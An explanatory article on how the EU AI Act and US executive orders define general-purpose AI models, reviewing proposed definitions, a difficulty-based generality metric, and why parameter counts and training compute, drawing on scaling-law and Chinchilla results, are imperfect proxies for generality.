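# Defining general-purpose AI in law: why model size and training compute became unreliable tests of generality

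## Why regulators need to know which AI models are general-purpose

A general-purpose AI model can competently do many different kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, writing a computer program and answering a medical question. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts special duties on companies that provide such models, so regulators need to know which models qualify. Because generality is hard to measure, legislators and officials have often used size instead, first the number of adjustable values inside a model and later the amount of arithmetic used to train it. Size was a fair guide when only very large models could do many things well, but it has become less reliable as smaller models have improved.

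The first draft of the Act, published in April 2021 by the European Commission, the EU's executive, had no category for these models. It sorted AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use for which a provider offers a system. Management Solutions (2021), a consultancy, noted that this followed existing product safety law. The maker of a ladder, for example, states what the ladder is for, and that use determines which safety rules apply. Much of the final law still works this way. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists software that scores exams, sorts job applicants' CVs or rates loan applicants as examples of high-risk AI. A spam filter may use much the same statistics, but it doesn't affect anyone's schooling or mortgage, and the law places almost no requirements on it.

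Sorting AI systems by purpose suits fixed-purpose systems, which can do only the tasks their makers built and trained them for. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) gives the example of facial recognition software, which is useless without a picture of a face and whose training limits what else it can recognise. The paper contrasts this with AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The game had one purpose, but players found that by typing the right instructions they could use all of GPT-3's abilities for quite different work.

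A law that regulates AI by its intended purpose fits general-purpose models poorly. If the law counts everything a model could do as its purpose, every chatbot is high-risk because it could be used to score exams. If the law treats the model as having no purpose, the model isn't covered. The Council of the EU (2021), where national governments negotiate, took the second approach in a compromise text, which said that general-purpose systems should not count as having an intended purpose and so would not trigger the draft law's requirements.

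That choice was reasonable, because harm usually comes from a particular use, and a company that turns a model into a CV sorter knows what it will be used for. But that company often did not train the model, and may be unable to find out what went into the training or where the model tends to fail. The Council and the European Parliament eventually added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

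### Models, systems and the arithmetic of training

An AI model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes in text, pictures or sound and outputs a prediction. An AI system is the product people use, which combines a model with an interface, tools and sources of data. AI Dungeon, for example, was a system that used the model GPT-3. A general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot, is a usable product built around a general-purpose AI model.

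A model's parameters are the values that training adjusts. A very small model might estimate the price of a house as *a* times its floor area plus *b*. Its two parameters are *a* and *b*, and training adjusts them until the estimates are close to the prices of houses already sold. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unreliable" might become the three tokens "un", "reli" and "able".

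FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is a count of arithmetic steps. The house formula takes one multiplication and one addition, so each estimate costs two FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer spends on training a model. For large models the totals are so big that people write them as powers of ten, 10^23 being a one with 23 zeros after it. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second. That is a speed, and the AI Act's thresholds concern totals.)

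Training a language model has two main phases, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. After "The capital of France is", for example, the training procedure shifts the model's parameters slightly to make "Paris" more likely. A model fresh from pre-training may respond to a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training refines that behaviour, for instance by having the model imitate good answers that people have written. Inference is the use of the finished model. When someone asks for a soup recipe, the model computes a reply token by token, and its parameters don't change. Inference also takes computation, which the figure for training compute excludes.

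### What follows from the classification

The European Commission describes the duties of general-purpose model providers in its published answers on the Act. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the provider is based. It must keep technical documentation covering the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, on request. It must also tell the companies that build on the model enough about its abilities and limits for them to meet their own obligations. This partly helps the CV-sorting firm, which cannot inspect the model it bought.

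Providers have two further duties because training uses a large amount of material, much of it possibly under copyright. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights holders' reservations of their rights, and they must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Releasing a model under a free and open-source licence can exempt the provider from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but not from the copyright policy or the summary.

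Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have additional duties. These models have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or have a comparable impact. Providers must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce the risks the models pose across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the risks these providers must address: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Providers that release their models under an open-source licence are not exempt from these duties.

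So the law has two tests, first whether a model is general and then whether it is among the most capable. They are easy to confuse, partly because training compute serves as evidence for both. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign of a general-purpose model, and the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. A chess program that can beat every human player but do nothing else falls outside the chapter on general-purpose models. A chatbot that handles letters, sums and travel plans competently falls within it, with the lighter set of duties, even if it is nowhere near the best at any of them.

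Only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model, so a model wrongly judged not to be general-purpose is also excluded from the systemic-risk category, however powerful it is. Wrongly judging a model to be general-purpose is less serious, but it puts paperwork on a company the chapter was never meant to cover.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine anyone under this chapter until 2 August 2026. The AI Office promised that, until then, it would treat companies that had signed the code of practice, a voluntary set of compliance measures, as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out all of it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict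 their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is best known for delaying the purpose-based part of the law. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start in December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start in August 2028. The amendments do not change the definition of a general-purpose AI model, the classification of systemic-risk models, the duties and fines for providers of either kind, or the 2027 deadline for older models.

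The Commission no longer has the power to approve a code of practice for general-purpose AI models by a formal implementing act, and it must publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The code carries more weight than a voluntary document normally would because there are no harmonised standards for these models yet. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the EU has officially recognised, and complying with one creates a legal presumption that a provider has met its obligations. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament.

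Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems based on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group made both the system and the model. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. Whether a chatbot's maker answers to the AI Office or to a national authority can therefore depend on whether the model inside counts as general-purpose. New Articles 75a to 75d allow the AI Office to inspect premises, order access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Under the Regulation's text, these powers apply to the AI systems covered by Article 75, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, presents them as powers over model providers. The power to fine providers over the models themselves comes from the original Act.

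### What a workable definition has to do

A definition can capture the idea of generality well and still be of little use to a company that has to apply it. During the negotiations, Uuk and colleagues cited a survey of EU start-ups about an earlier draft definition. In the survey, 13% of companies were not sure whether their products were general-purpose, and 45% said that theirs were. The 45% may be the more worrying figure, since it is hard to believe that nearly half of Europe's AI start-ups had built anything like GPT-3. The draft had no clear criteria for what it covered, and Uuk and colleagues thought it might even include linear regression, the method behind the two-parameter house-price formula.

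They ask that any criterion be practical, flexible and future-proof. By practical they mean that telling general-purpose from fixed-purpose systems should be straightforward, leave little uncertainty and not burden companies unduly. The Act's timing makes this harder. Its duties apply once a model goes on the market, so a provider needs to know before launch whether its model is general-purpose, and preferably well before, because documenting training data during training is far easier than reconstructing the record afterwards. Duties can start even earlier for systemic-risk models, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. Tests on a finished model come too late for that. Such tests may also be incomplete, since, as Uuk and colleagues point out, a model's creators may not know everything it can do even after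 they have trained it.

To be flexible, the same criterion should work for language, vision, speech and robotics. A written exam is therefore not enough, because it cannot classify a model that makes video or steers a robot arm. The criterion should also last, since a legal definition may have to hold for years. More than three years passed between the Commission's proposal for the Act and the final text, and ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the negotiations. The Act will not apply in full until August 2028, over seven years after the proposal. Uuk and colleagues would accept either a method that anticipates new technology or one that officials can revise quickly when it arrives, but would prefer a method that does both.

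Companies may also try to game the tests, since a low score could help them avoid these duties. Uuk and colleagues warn that developers could deliberately stay below a threshold for the number of tasks a system performs, or deliberately do badly on a standardised test. An examiner who sees a poor result then has to work out whether the model cannot do the task or its developer made it fail.

These demands conflict. A numerical threshold is easy to apply, but it becomes outdated and gives companies a reason to stay just below it. A broad phrase such as "a wide range of distinct tasks" lasts longer but leaves the start-up unsure whether its model qualifies. The EU uses both, with a broad phrase in the Act and a number in Commission guidelines that officials can revise without amending the Act. Companies can check their models against that number, but they still can't be certain of their legal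 position because the guidelines are not binding, the Commission expects to judge each case on its specifics, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

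## What "generality" means and how it differs from capability

A regulator applying a phrase such as "a wide range of distinct tasks" has to decide what makes a range wide and what makes two tasks distinct. Generality is the breadth and evenness of a system's competence across different kinds of task. Capability is how well a system performs, whether on one task or many. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, beat the world's best players at the board game Go, but it can't do anything else. An assistant that writes passable emails, adds up most restaurant bills and gets the gist of a Spanish menu is much more general, even if it does none of these things well.

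Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of GPT-4 playing chess. OpenAI did not set out to teach GPT-4 chess, and the model probably learned it from descriptions of games in its training text. It could handle the basics but played badly, and sometimes got the position of the pieces wrong.

Boine and Rolnick conclude that a threshold of overall capability cannot define general-purpose systems. They accept that more capable systems can usually, but not always, do a greater variety of tasks. In their view, the most important factor is what people can use a system for, including uses its provider never considered. They cite researchers who used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, software that US judges and probation officers have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The term "general-purpose AI" has also caused confusion,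 because some computer scientists had already used it to mean artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability at most tasks. That older meaning combines generality with high capability.

### Four kinds of breadth

In *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues (2022) wanted to give the EU a definition that would separate general-purpose systems from fixed-purpose ones. In a post on the OECD's AI policy site, *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, they write that such a definition could be based on a system's abilities, domains, tasks or outputs.

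Abilities are broad categories of processing, such as language, vision or robotics. Domains are the sectors where people use the system, such as healthcare or education. Tasks are specific problems with a goal, such as summarising a report. Outputs are what the system produces, such as an essay or a series of moves in a game.

A system can be broad in one of these respects and narrow in the others. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, so its only ability is vision and its only task is labelling. Its outputs are also narrow, although a list of 10,000 labels allows more variety than a list of two. But its domains can be very broad, since its maker might sell it to a supermarket, a wildlife charity and an insurer. The classifier could therefore count as general-purpose under a law that measured breadth by domain, but not under one that measured it by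 ability, task or output. Driving a car, by contrast, is a single task that draws on many abilities.

Gutierrez and colleagues chose to define generality in terms of tasks rather than abilities, partly because machine learning researchers already use the term "task" in a standard way. An examiner can check the result of a task such as "Summarise this judgment in 200 words", whereas an ability such as "processing text" is too vague to test.

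Their choice also separates two ways a system can come to do many things. It may do tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, or its maker may have bundled many fixed-purpose systems. The difference matters to regulators because the maker of a bundle can list its tasks in advance, so rules based on intended purpose still work reasonably well for bundles.

### Measuring how evenly competence is spread

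Even scores across several tasks can be a misleading measure of generality. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) compare two imaginary systems that both average 62.5% over six tasks. The first gets some marks on every task. The second gets none on two of them and so looks less general, but it does consistently well on easy problems and fails on hard ones. The first fails some problems at every level of difficulty, including every problem from one of the test's four domains.

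Their measure is therefore based on difficulty. A fully general system solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. That level may be low, as long as there are no gaps below it. For each level of difficulty *h*, let ψ(*h*) be the share of problems at that level that the system solves. Then:

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*. This is the area under a graph of success against difficulty.
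- Weighted success: *M* = ∫ *h* · ψ(*h*) d*h*. Successes on harder problems count for more.
- Spread: *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)
- Generality: Γ = 1/*S*

A system that solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing harder has an *M* of Ψ²/2, the lowest possible for that capability, and a spread of zero. If another system has the same capability but misses some easy problems and solves some hard ones, its *M* and spread are higher and its generality is lower.

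Suppose two invented systems each attempt 16 problems, covering four kinds of task at four levels of difficulty. Each level takes up one unit of the difficulty scale, with midpoints at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. A 1 means that the system solved the problem. These are the generalist's results:

| Task | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sums | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Translation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
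| Coding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share solved | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

And these are the specialist's:

| Task | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sums | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Translation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share solved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both systems solve eight problems, and the bottom row of each table adds up to a capability of 2. For the generalist, *M* = (0.5 × 1) + (1.5 × 0.75) + (2.5 × 0.25) = 2.25. Its spread is √(4.5 − 4), or about 0.71, and its generality is about 1.41. For the specialist, *M* = 0.5 × (0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 + 3.5) = 4. Its spread is √(8 − 4) = 2, and its generality is 0.5. So the generalist is nearly three times as general as the specialist, with the same capability.

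Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to +1 so they can compare tests with different difficulty scales. A score of 0 means that success does not depend on difficulty, as with the specialist above.

Their data suggest that capability and generality are separate. Among 496 people who solved maze puzzles, the correlation between capability and rescaled generality was only 0.03. In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs completed series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were designed for but failed simple ones that followed another pattern.

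However, the formula doesn't account for the kinds of task being tested. If the exam had included only sums and coding, the specialist would have solved every problem and its generality would have been infinite. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species, about as fixed a purpose as a system can have. The programs' average rescaled generality was 0.75, compared with 0.31 for the people solving mazes. The measure describes how evenly a system copes with the problems the examiner has chosen, so it reflects breadth only if those problems are varied.

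The examiner must also decide how to rate difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated the flowers differently, the average rose to 0.84 and a different program ranked as the most general. A provider that disliked its result could dispute either choice. Researchers have since proposed test batteries for the AI Act's own definition. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, for example, combines scores from several cognitive domains into one measure of generality.

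### The definitions proposed in 2022 and 2023

During the negotiations over the Act, most proposed definitions described generality in words. The Council's early wording covered systems "able to perform generally applicable functions". By October 2022, according to a brief by Mozilla (2022), the Council's draft instead covered systems that the provider intended to perform such functions, including translation, question answering, pattern detection, and image or speech recognition. That wording went into the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the common position that national governments adopted in December.

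In 2021, calling a system general-purpose exempted it from the draft law's requirements. Boine and Rolnick describe how the Council reversed this in May 2022. Providers of general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, unless they had explicitly excluded those uses in their instructions. The Council later postponed these duties until the Commission could work out how to apply them, but from May onwards a broader definition meant obligations for more companies.

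Gutierrez and colleagues proposed a narrower definition, under which a general-purpose system can do, or be adapted to do, several different tasks, and its developers did not deliberately train it for all of them. In 2023 Campos and Laurent offered a similar definition, but they required the tasks to be valuable and excluded those a system could do only after adaptation.

Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe general-purpose models as trained on "especially large datasets" to perform many tasks. This makes them well suited to transfer learning, in which a developer uses what a model learned on one task as the starting point for another. Engler and Renda were describing the technology rather than drafting a legal test, but Uuk and colleagues include their description among the proposed definitions.

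Writing in 2022 for the non-profit The Future Society, Moës suggested two definitions. His preferred one covers any system that scores above a set percentage on an official EU test of generality, which a European Benchmarking Institute would run. Neither the test nor the institute existed, so he also offered a temporary definition, covering systems that one can reasonably expect to carry out, without substantial modification, a broad range of tasks (perhaps ten or more) from an official EU list.

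Five systems show how far these definitions differ. The first is a linear regression, such as a formula that estimates a house's price from its floor area. The second is a system trained only to translate. The third is a voice assistant made up of separate models, each trained for one job. The fourth is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play board games and video games without being given the rules. The fifth is GPT-3.

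| Criterion | Linear regression | Translation system | Voice assistant | MuZero | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generally applicable functions | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Range of tasks, some not trained for | No | No | No | Disputable | Yes |
| Large dataset, many tasks | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Valuable tasks, some not trained for | No | No | No | Disputable | Yes |
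| Score on an official test | No | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not | Probably |
| Ten tasks from an official list | No | Depends on the list | Yes, if it does ten | Depends on the list | Yes |

GPT-3 is the easy case. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token, and people then used it for translation and programming.

The house-price regression could come under the Council's definition, as Uuk and colleagues warned, because the definition lists "pattern detection" as a function. But the regression has one use, and nobody intends it to have others. A company that sells regression software for any kind of data would find it harder to argue that its product isn't generally applicable.

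The Council's wording covers the translation system, because translation is on its list. A hospital, a court and a tourist can all use the system, but it performs only one task across these domains, so Gutierrez and colleagues would call it fixed-purpose. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, though. A developer might train a system to translate between French and English and between English and Finnish, then find that it can also translate French to Finnish. Whether it has learned a new task depends on whether translation counts as one task or each pair of languages counts as a separate task.

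The voice assistant is a bundle of fixed-purpose systems under the definition from Gutierrez and colleagues, though it may seem versatile to its owner because it sets timers, plays music and reads out the weather. Moës's temporary version ignores how a system learned its tasks, so ten narrow models in one product could qualify as general-purpose. That is practical because outsiders can observe what a product does much more easily than they can reconstruct its training. But duties meant for the developer of one versatile model make little sense for ten simple ones.

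MuZero is harder to classify. Gutierrez and colleagues count it as general-purpose, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so only the learning method is general. The same is true of linear regression, which can fit a line to almost any data, although each fitted line makes only one kind of prediction. If MuZero qualifies because of what its method can learn, it is hard to explain why linear regression does not.

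Engler and Renda's definition has a different weakness. It requires a large dataset, so it would exclude a model that gained the same breadth from less data.

### What the start-up survey measured

The draft definition's breadth helps explain why 45% of start-ups in appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) called their systems general-purpose and 13% were unsure. The survey drew on 113 start-ups in six EU countries, 112 of which answered this question, so the 45% represents about 50 companies. The questionnaire used the Council's earlier wording, about systems able to perform functions such as image or speech recognition. A company that sold image recognition could correctly answer yes. The organisers seem to have read the wording the same way, since their questionnaire for investors gave the example of "any Computer Vision startup" with several possible uses for its models.

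The survey is weaker evidence about start-ups in general. By some estimates, Europe had as many as 1,600 AI start-ups. appliedAI did not control for how well respondents understood the Act, and about a third had not looked into it before the survey. The organisers also wanted lighter rules for start-ups. The 45% figure is therefore better evidence of how much the wording could cover than of how many companies had built versatile systems.

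Some researchers thought a broad definition was an advantage. A policy brief published by the AI Now Institute, with more than 50 signatories, argued that the Act would last only if it covered a spectrum of technologies, not just chatbots and language models, and called the Council's definition a good model. The concern about covering only chatbots and language models is fair, but a definition can cover many technologies without covering single-task products. The definition from Gutierrez and colleagues includes image generators and language models but excludes a system that only translates.

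### Four ways to count distinct tasks

Any definition based on tasks needs a way to tell one task from another. Uuk and colleagues examine four approaches, which they call quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence. They think the approaches work best together, but suggest that the EU set a threshold for each and treat a system as general-purpose if it passes any of them. Under that rule, one badly chosen threshold would be enough to classify a narrow system as general-purpose.

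Quantity means counting the tasks a system can do, as in Moës's temporary definition. The count depends heavily on which list of tasks is used. O*NET, a US database of occupations, describes work in about 19,500 task statements, but also groups it into about 300 broader activities, such as analysing data or coaching. "Recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them are separate tasks on the long list, though one memo could do both. A tool that only wrote policy memos might therefore be counted as doing ten tasks on the long list but only one or two on the short one.

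Replacing the fixed number with a percentage would not solve this, because a list may divide some kinds of work more finely than others. Other lists have gaps. BIG-bench, a collection of 213 tests for language models, includes finding legal chess moves but would be of little use to a regulator classifying an image generator. Experts would also have to update any official list as new products created new tasks.

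Performance is how well a system does each task. A simple autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, and a count of possible tasks would include that one even though the result would be terrible. Requiring competence avoids that problem, but someone then has to decide what to measure and set a pass mark for every task. Uuk and colleagues cite HELM, a project that evaluates language models on several measures because a useful system has to satisfy more than one value. A pass mark also brings capability back into the definition, because a system that does a hundred things fairly well may count as narrow if the mark is high.

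Adaptability is how easily a system takes on a new task. A developer can show it a few examples or fine-tune it, which means training it further on material for the new task. Uuk and colleagues suggest looking for systems that do well with few or no examples. This approach works for images, video and robotics as well as language, but they note that not every system without a fixed purpose can learn this way. With enough retraining, many narrow networks could do a different job, so a legal test would need to limit how much retraining counts.

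Emergence refers to abilities that appear as a system grows. For example, Uuk and colleagues write that a model with 100 billion parameters can do tasks that a similar model with one billion cannot. They cite a list of more than 100 such abilities, although researchers have since disputed how sudden these changes are. An emergent ability is good evidence that a model has no fixed purpose, because its developer did not plan for that ability. But regulators cannot always identify such models in advance, and most of the evidence came from language models. A system without emergent abilities may still be general-purpose, so Uuk and colleagues do not consider emergence an ideal test.

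## How parameter counts and training compute came to stand in for generality

A developer knows before training how many parameters a model will have and roughly how much computation the training will take. By contrast, nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and experts can argue for years over which tasks a general-purpose model should be able to do. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers linked parameter counts and training compute to what language models could do, and governments then adopted both as measures of generality.

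### GPT-3 and the first scaling laws

Researchers measure a language model's prediction error, or loss, by checking how much probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and the next token was "Paris", the loss for that token is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text.

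Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that loss fell along smooth curves as they added parameters, data or compute. The curves were power laws, in which multiplying the input by a fixed amount always cuts the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the number of parameters cut it by about 5%, as long as there was enough data. For compute, the relationship was roughly:

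L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, cutting it by 11%. The network's internal design mattered much less. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on its loss. This made it reasonable to describe a model by its size alone.

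"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models rather than more data. For ten times the compute, it recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger but using only 1.8 times as many training tokens.

OpenAI followed this approach with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the largest of which was GPT-3. They gave the models tasks in plain text, often with 10 to 100 worked examples, without changing any parameters. GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions, add three-digit numbers, unscramble words and use an invented word after reading its definition once. It still did poorly on some tests, including one that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another.

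The larger models also made better use of examples. In a test that required models to supply the last word of a passage, examples in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's by 10%. A single large model could apparently learn a new task from a page of text, whereas earlier models had usually needed thousands of examples and further training.

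All eight models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the larger ones also used more compute. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether parameters or compute were responsible for the improvement. Comparing the leading models of the next two years couldn't show this either, since most of their developers also used about 300 billion tokens. While developers kept to that amount, ranking models by parameters gave much the same order as ranking them by compute, and parameters were easier to count.

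Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University (2021) named these models in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They considered the name "general-purpose model" but thought it failed to convey that such a model is unfinished and needs adapting. They argued that transfer learning makes these models possible and scale makes them powerful. But their definition has no minimum size, and one of their main examples, Google's BERT, had only about 300 million parameters.

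### Chinchilla and the arithmetic of training compute

Developers can estimate training compute from two numbers, using a formula that Kaplan and colleagues derived. Running one token through a model takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, another four FLOP. With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total is:

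C = 6ND

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this estimate with a fuller count for six models and found that the two differed by at most 10%.

In "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues mainly sought the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and training tokens. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should increase both in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer partly because they used the same training schedule for every model, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have.

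Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, tested their conclusion against Gopher, the company's own 280-billion-parameter model. Their new model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training data. The formula gives these totals:

- Gopher: 6 × (280 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP
- Chinchilla: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

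The gap between the totals means little, because Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal and give Gopher's as either 5.76 × 10^23 or 6.3 × 10^23, depending on how detailed the count is.

The table also includes GPT-3 and MT-NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%. In LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage, here without being given any examples.

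| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6ND (FLOP) | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 43.9% | 76.2% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 60.0% | 74.5% |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | not given | 76.6% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 67.6% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, tied in two and lost in four. It also did better on 58 of 62 BIG-bench tasks. Chinchilla was the smallest model in the table and did best on both tests, so a regulator who ranked these models by parameter count would have put it last.

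Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that helps explain the result:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is error that no model could remove, because human writing is not fully predictable. The second term is error from having too few parameters, and the third is error from having too little data. For Gopher, the second term is about 0.05 and the third about 0.25. Most of the error that DeepMind could still reduce came from a shortage of data, so a larger model would barely have helped. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the second term to about 0.08, but its extra data lowers the third to about 0.16, so its predicted loss is 1.94, compared with 1.99 for Gopher.

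Chinchilla was only one large model, and DeepMind also changed the method for adjusting its parameters, which helped a little. But DeepMind had predicted the result from 400 smaller runs. It trained Gopher on about one token per parameter and Chinchilla on 20. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model with a long training run takes little compute to use afterwards. Parameter counts therefore understate how much training these models have had.

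Training compute is a better guide than parameter count because it also reflects the amount of training data, but it does not rank the four models correctly either. MT-NLG used nearly 50% more compute than Chinchilla and scored worse on almost every test given to both. Its developers had used the compute to train a larger model rather than to train on more data.

### How the numbers entered law and policy

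The US government used both numbers in *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly in the Stanford group's language, as a model trained on broad data and useful in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious security risk, or be easy to modify to do so. Although the Chinchilla paper had come out a year and a half earlier, the order set a minimum of "tens of billions of parameters", which excluded a model with seven billion parameters, however capable it was.

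The order used training compute to determine which developers had to report to the government. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations, over 300 times GPT-3's total (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). No developer had officially reported a model trained with that much compute by July 2024. Companies training a model above the threshold had to tell the government about their plans, how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order presented these figures as a starting point and told the Secretary of Commerce to define the conditions for reporting and keep them up to date.

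The order lasted less than 15 months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that another order rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models". According to the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold for that category.

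The EU used both parameter counts and training compute too. Besides the FLOP thresholds, a recital in the AI Act mentions one billion parameters as a sign of generality. In China, scholars who drafted a possible AI law in 2024 listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI".

### The four premises behind the proxy

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a way to find dangerous models. Using compute to find general-purpose models is a different matter, and it makes sense only if four things are true:

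1. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error.
2. Lower prediction error makes the model competent at more tasks.
3. Reaching a given breadth takes a roughly stable amount of training compute.
4. Training fixes what the finished product can do.

Better training methods have since weakened the third premise, while document search, tools and longer reasoning have weakened the fourth. Both premises depend on the first two, which come from research on scaling.

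### More compute does lower prediction error

The evidence that more training compute lowers prediction error is strong. Kaplan and colleagues found this pattern in models they trained themselves, and it continued with little deviation when GPT-3 extended the range of compute by another factor of 100.

A larger comparison appears in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It presents data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, on 231 language models from many developers. Models trained with more compute clearly tended to have lower loss. Developers of later models had both more compute and better methods, so this evidence is less clean than a controlled experiment, but it shows that the relationship holds well beyond OpenAI's own models.

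Scaling laws are still patterns in data rather than laws of nature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats them as local fits because the slope can differ between experiments. The curve must also flatten eventually, since some error cannot be removed. Developers can also use compute inefficiently, as happened with MT-NLG. None of this matters much for a threshold set in powers of ten, because few companies would mistakenly use ten times too much compute on a training run.

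### Lower error helps on average, but not on every task

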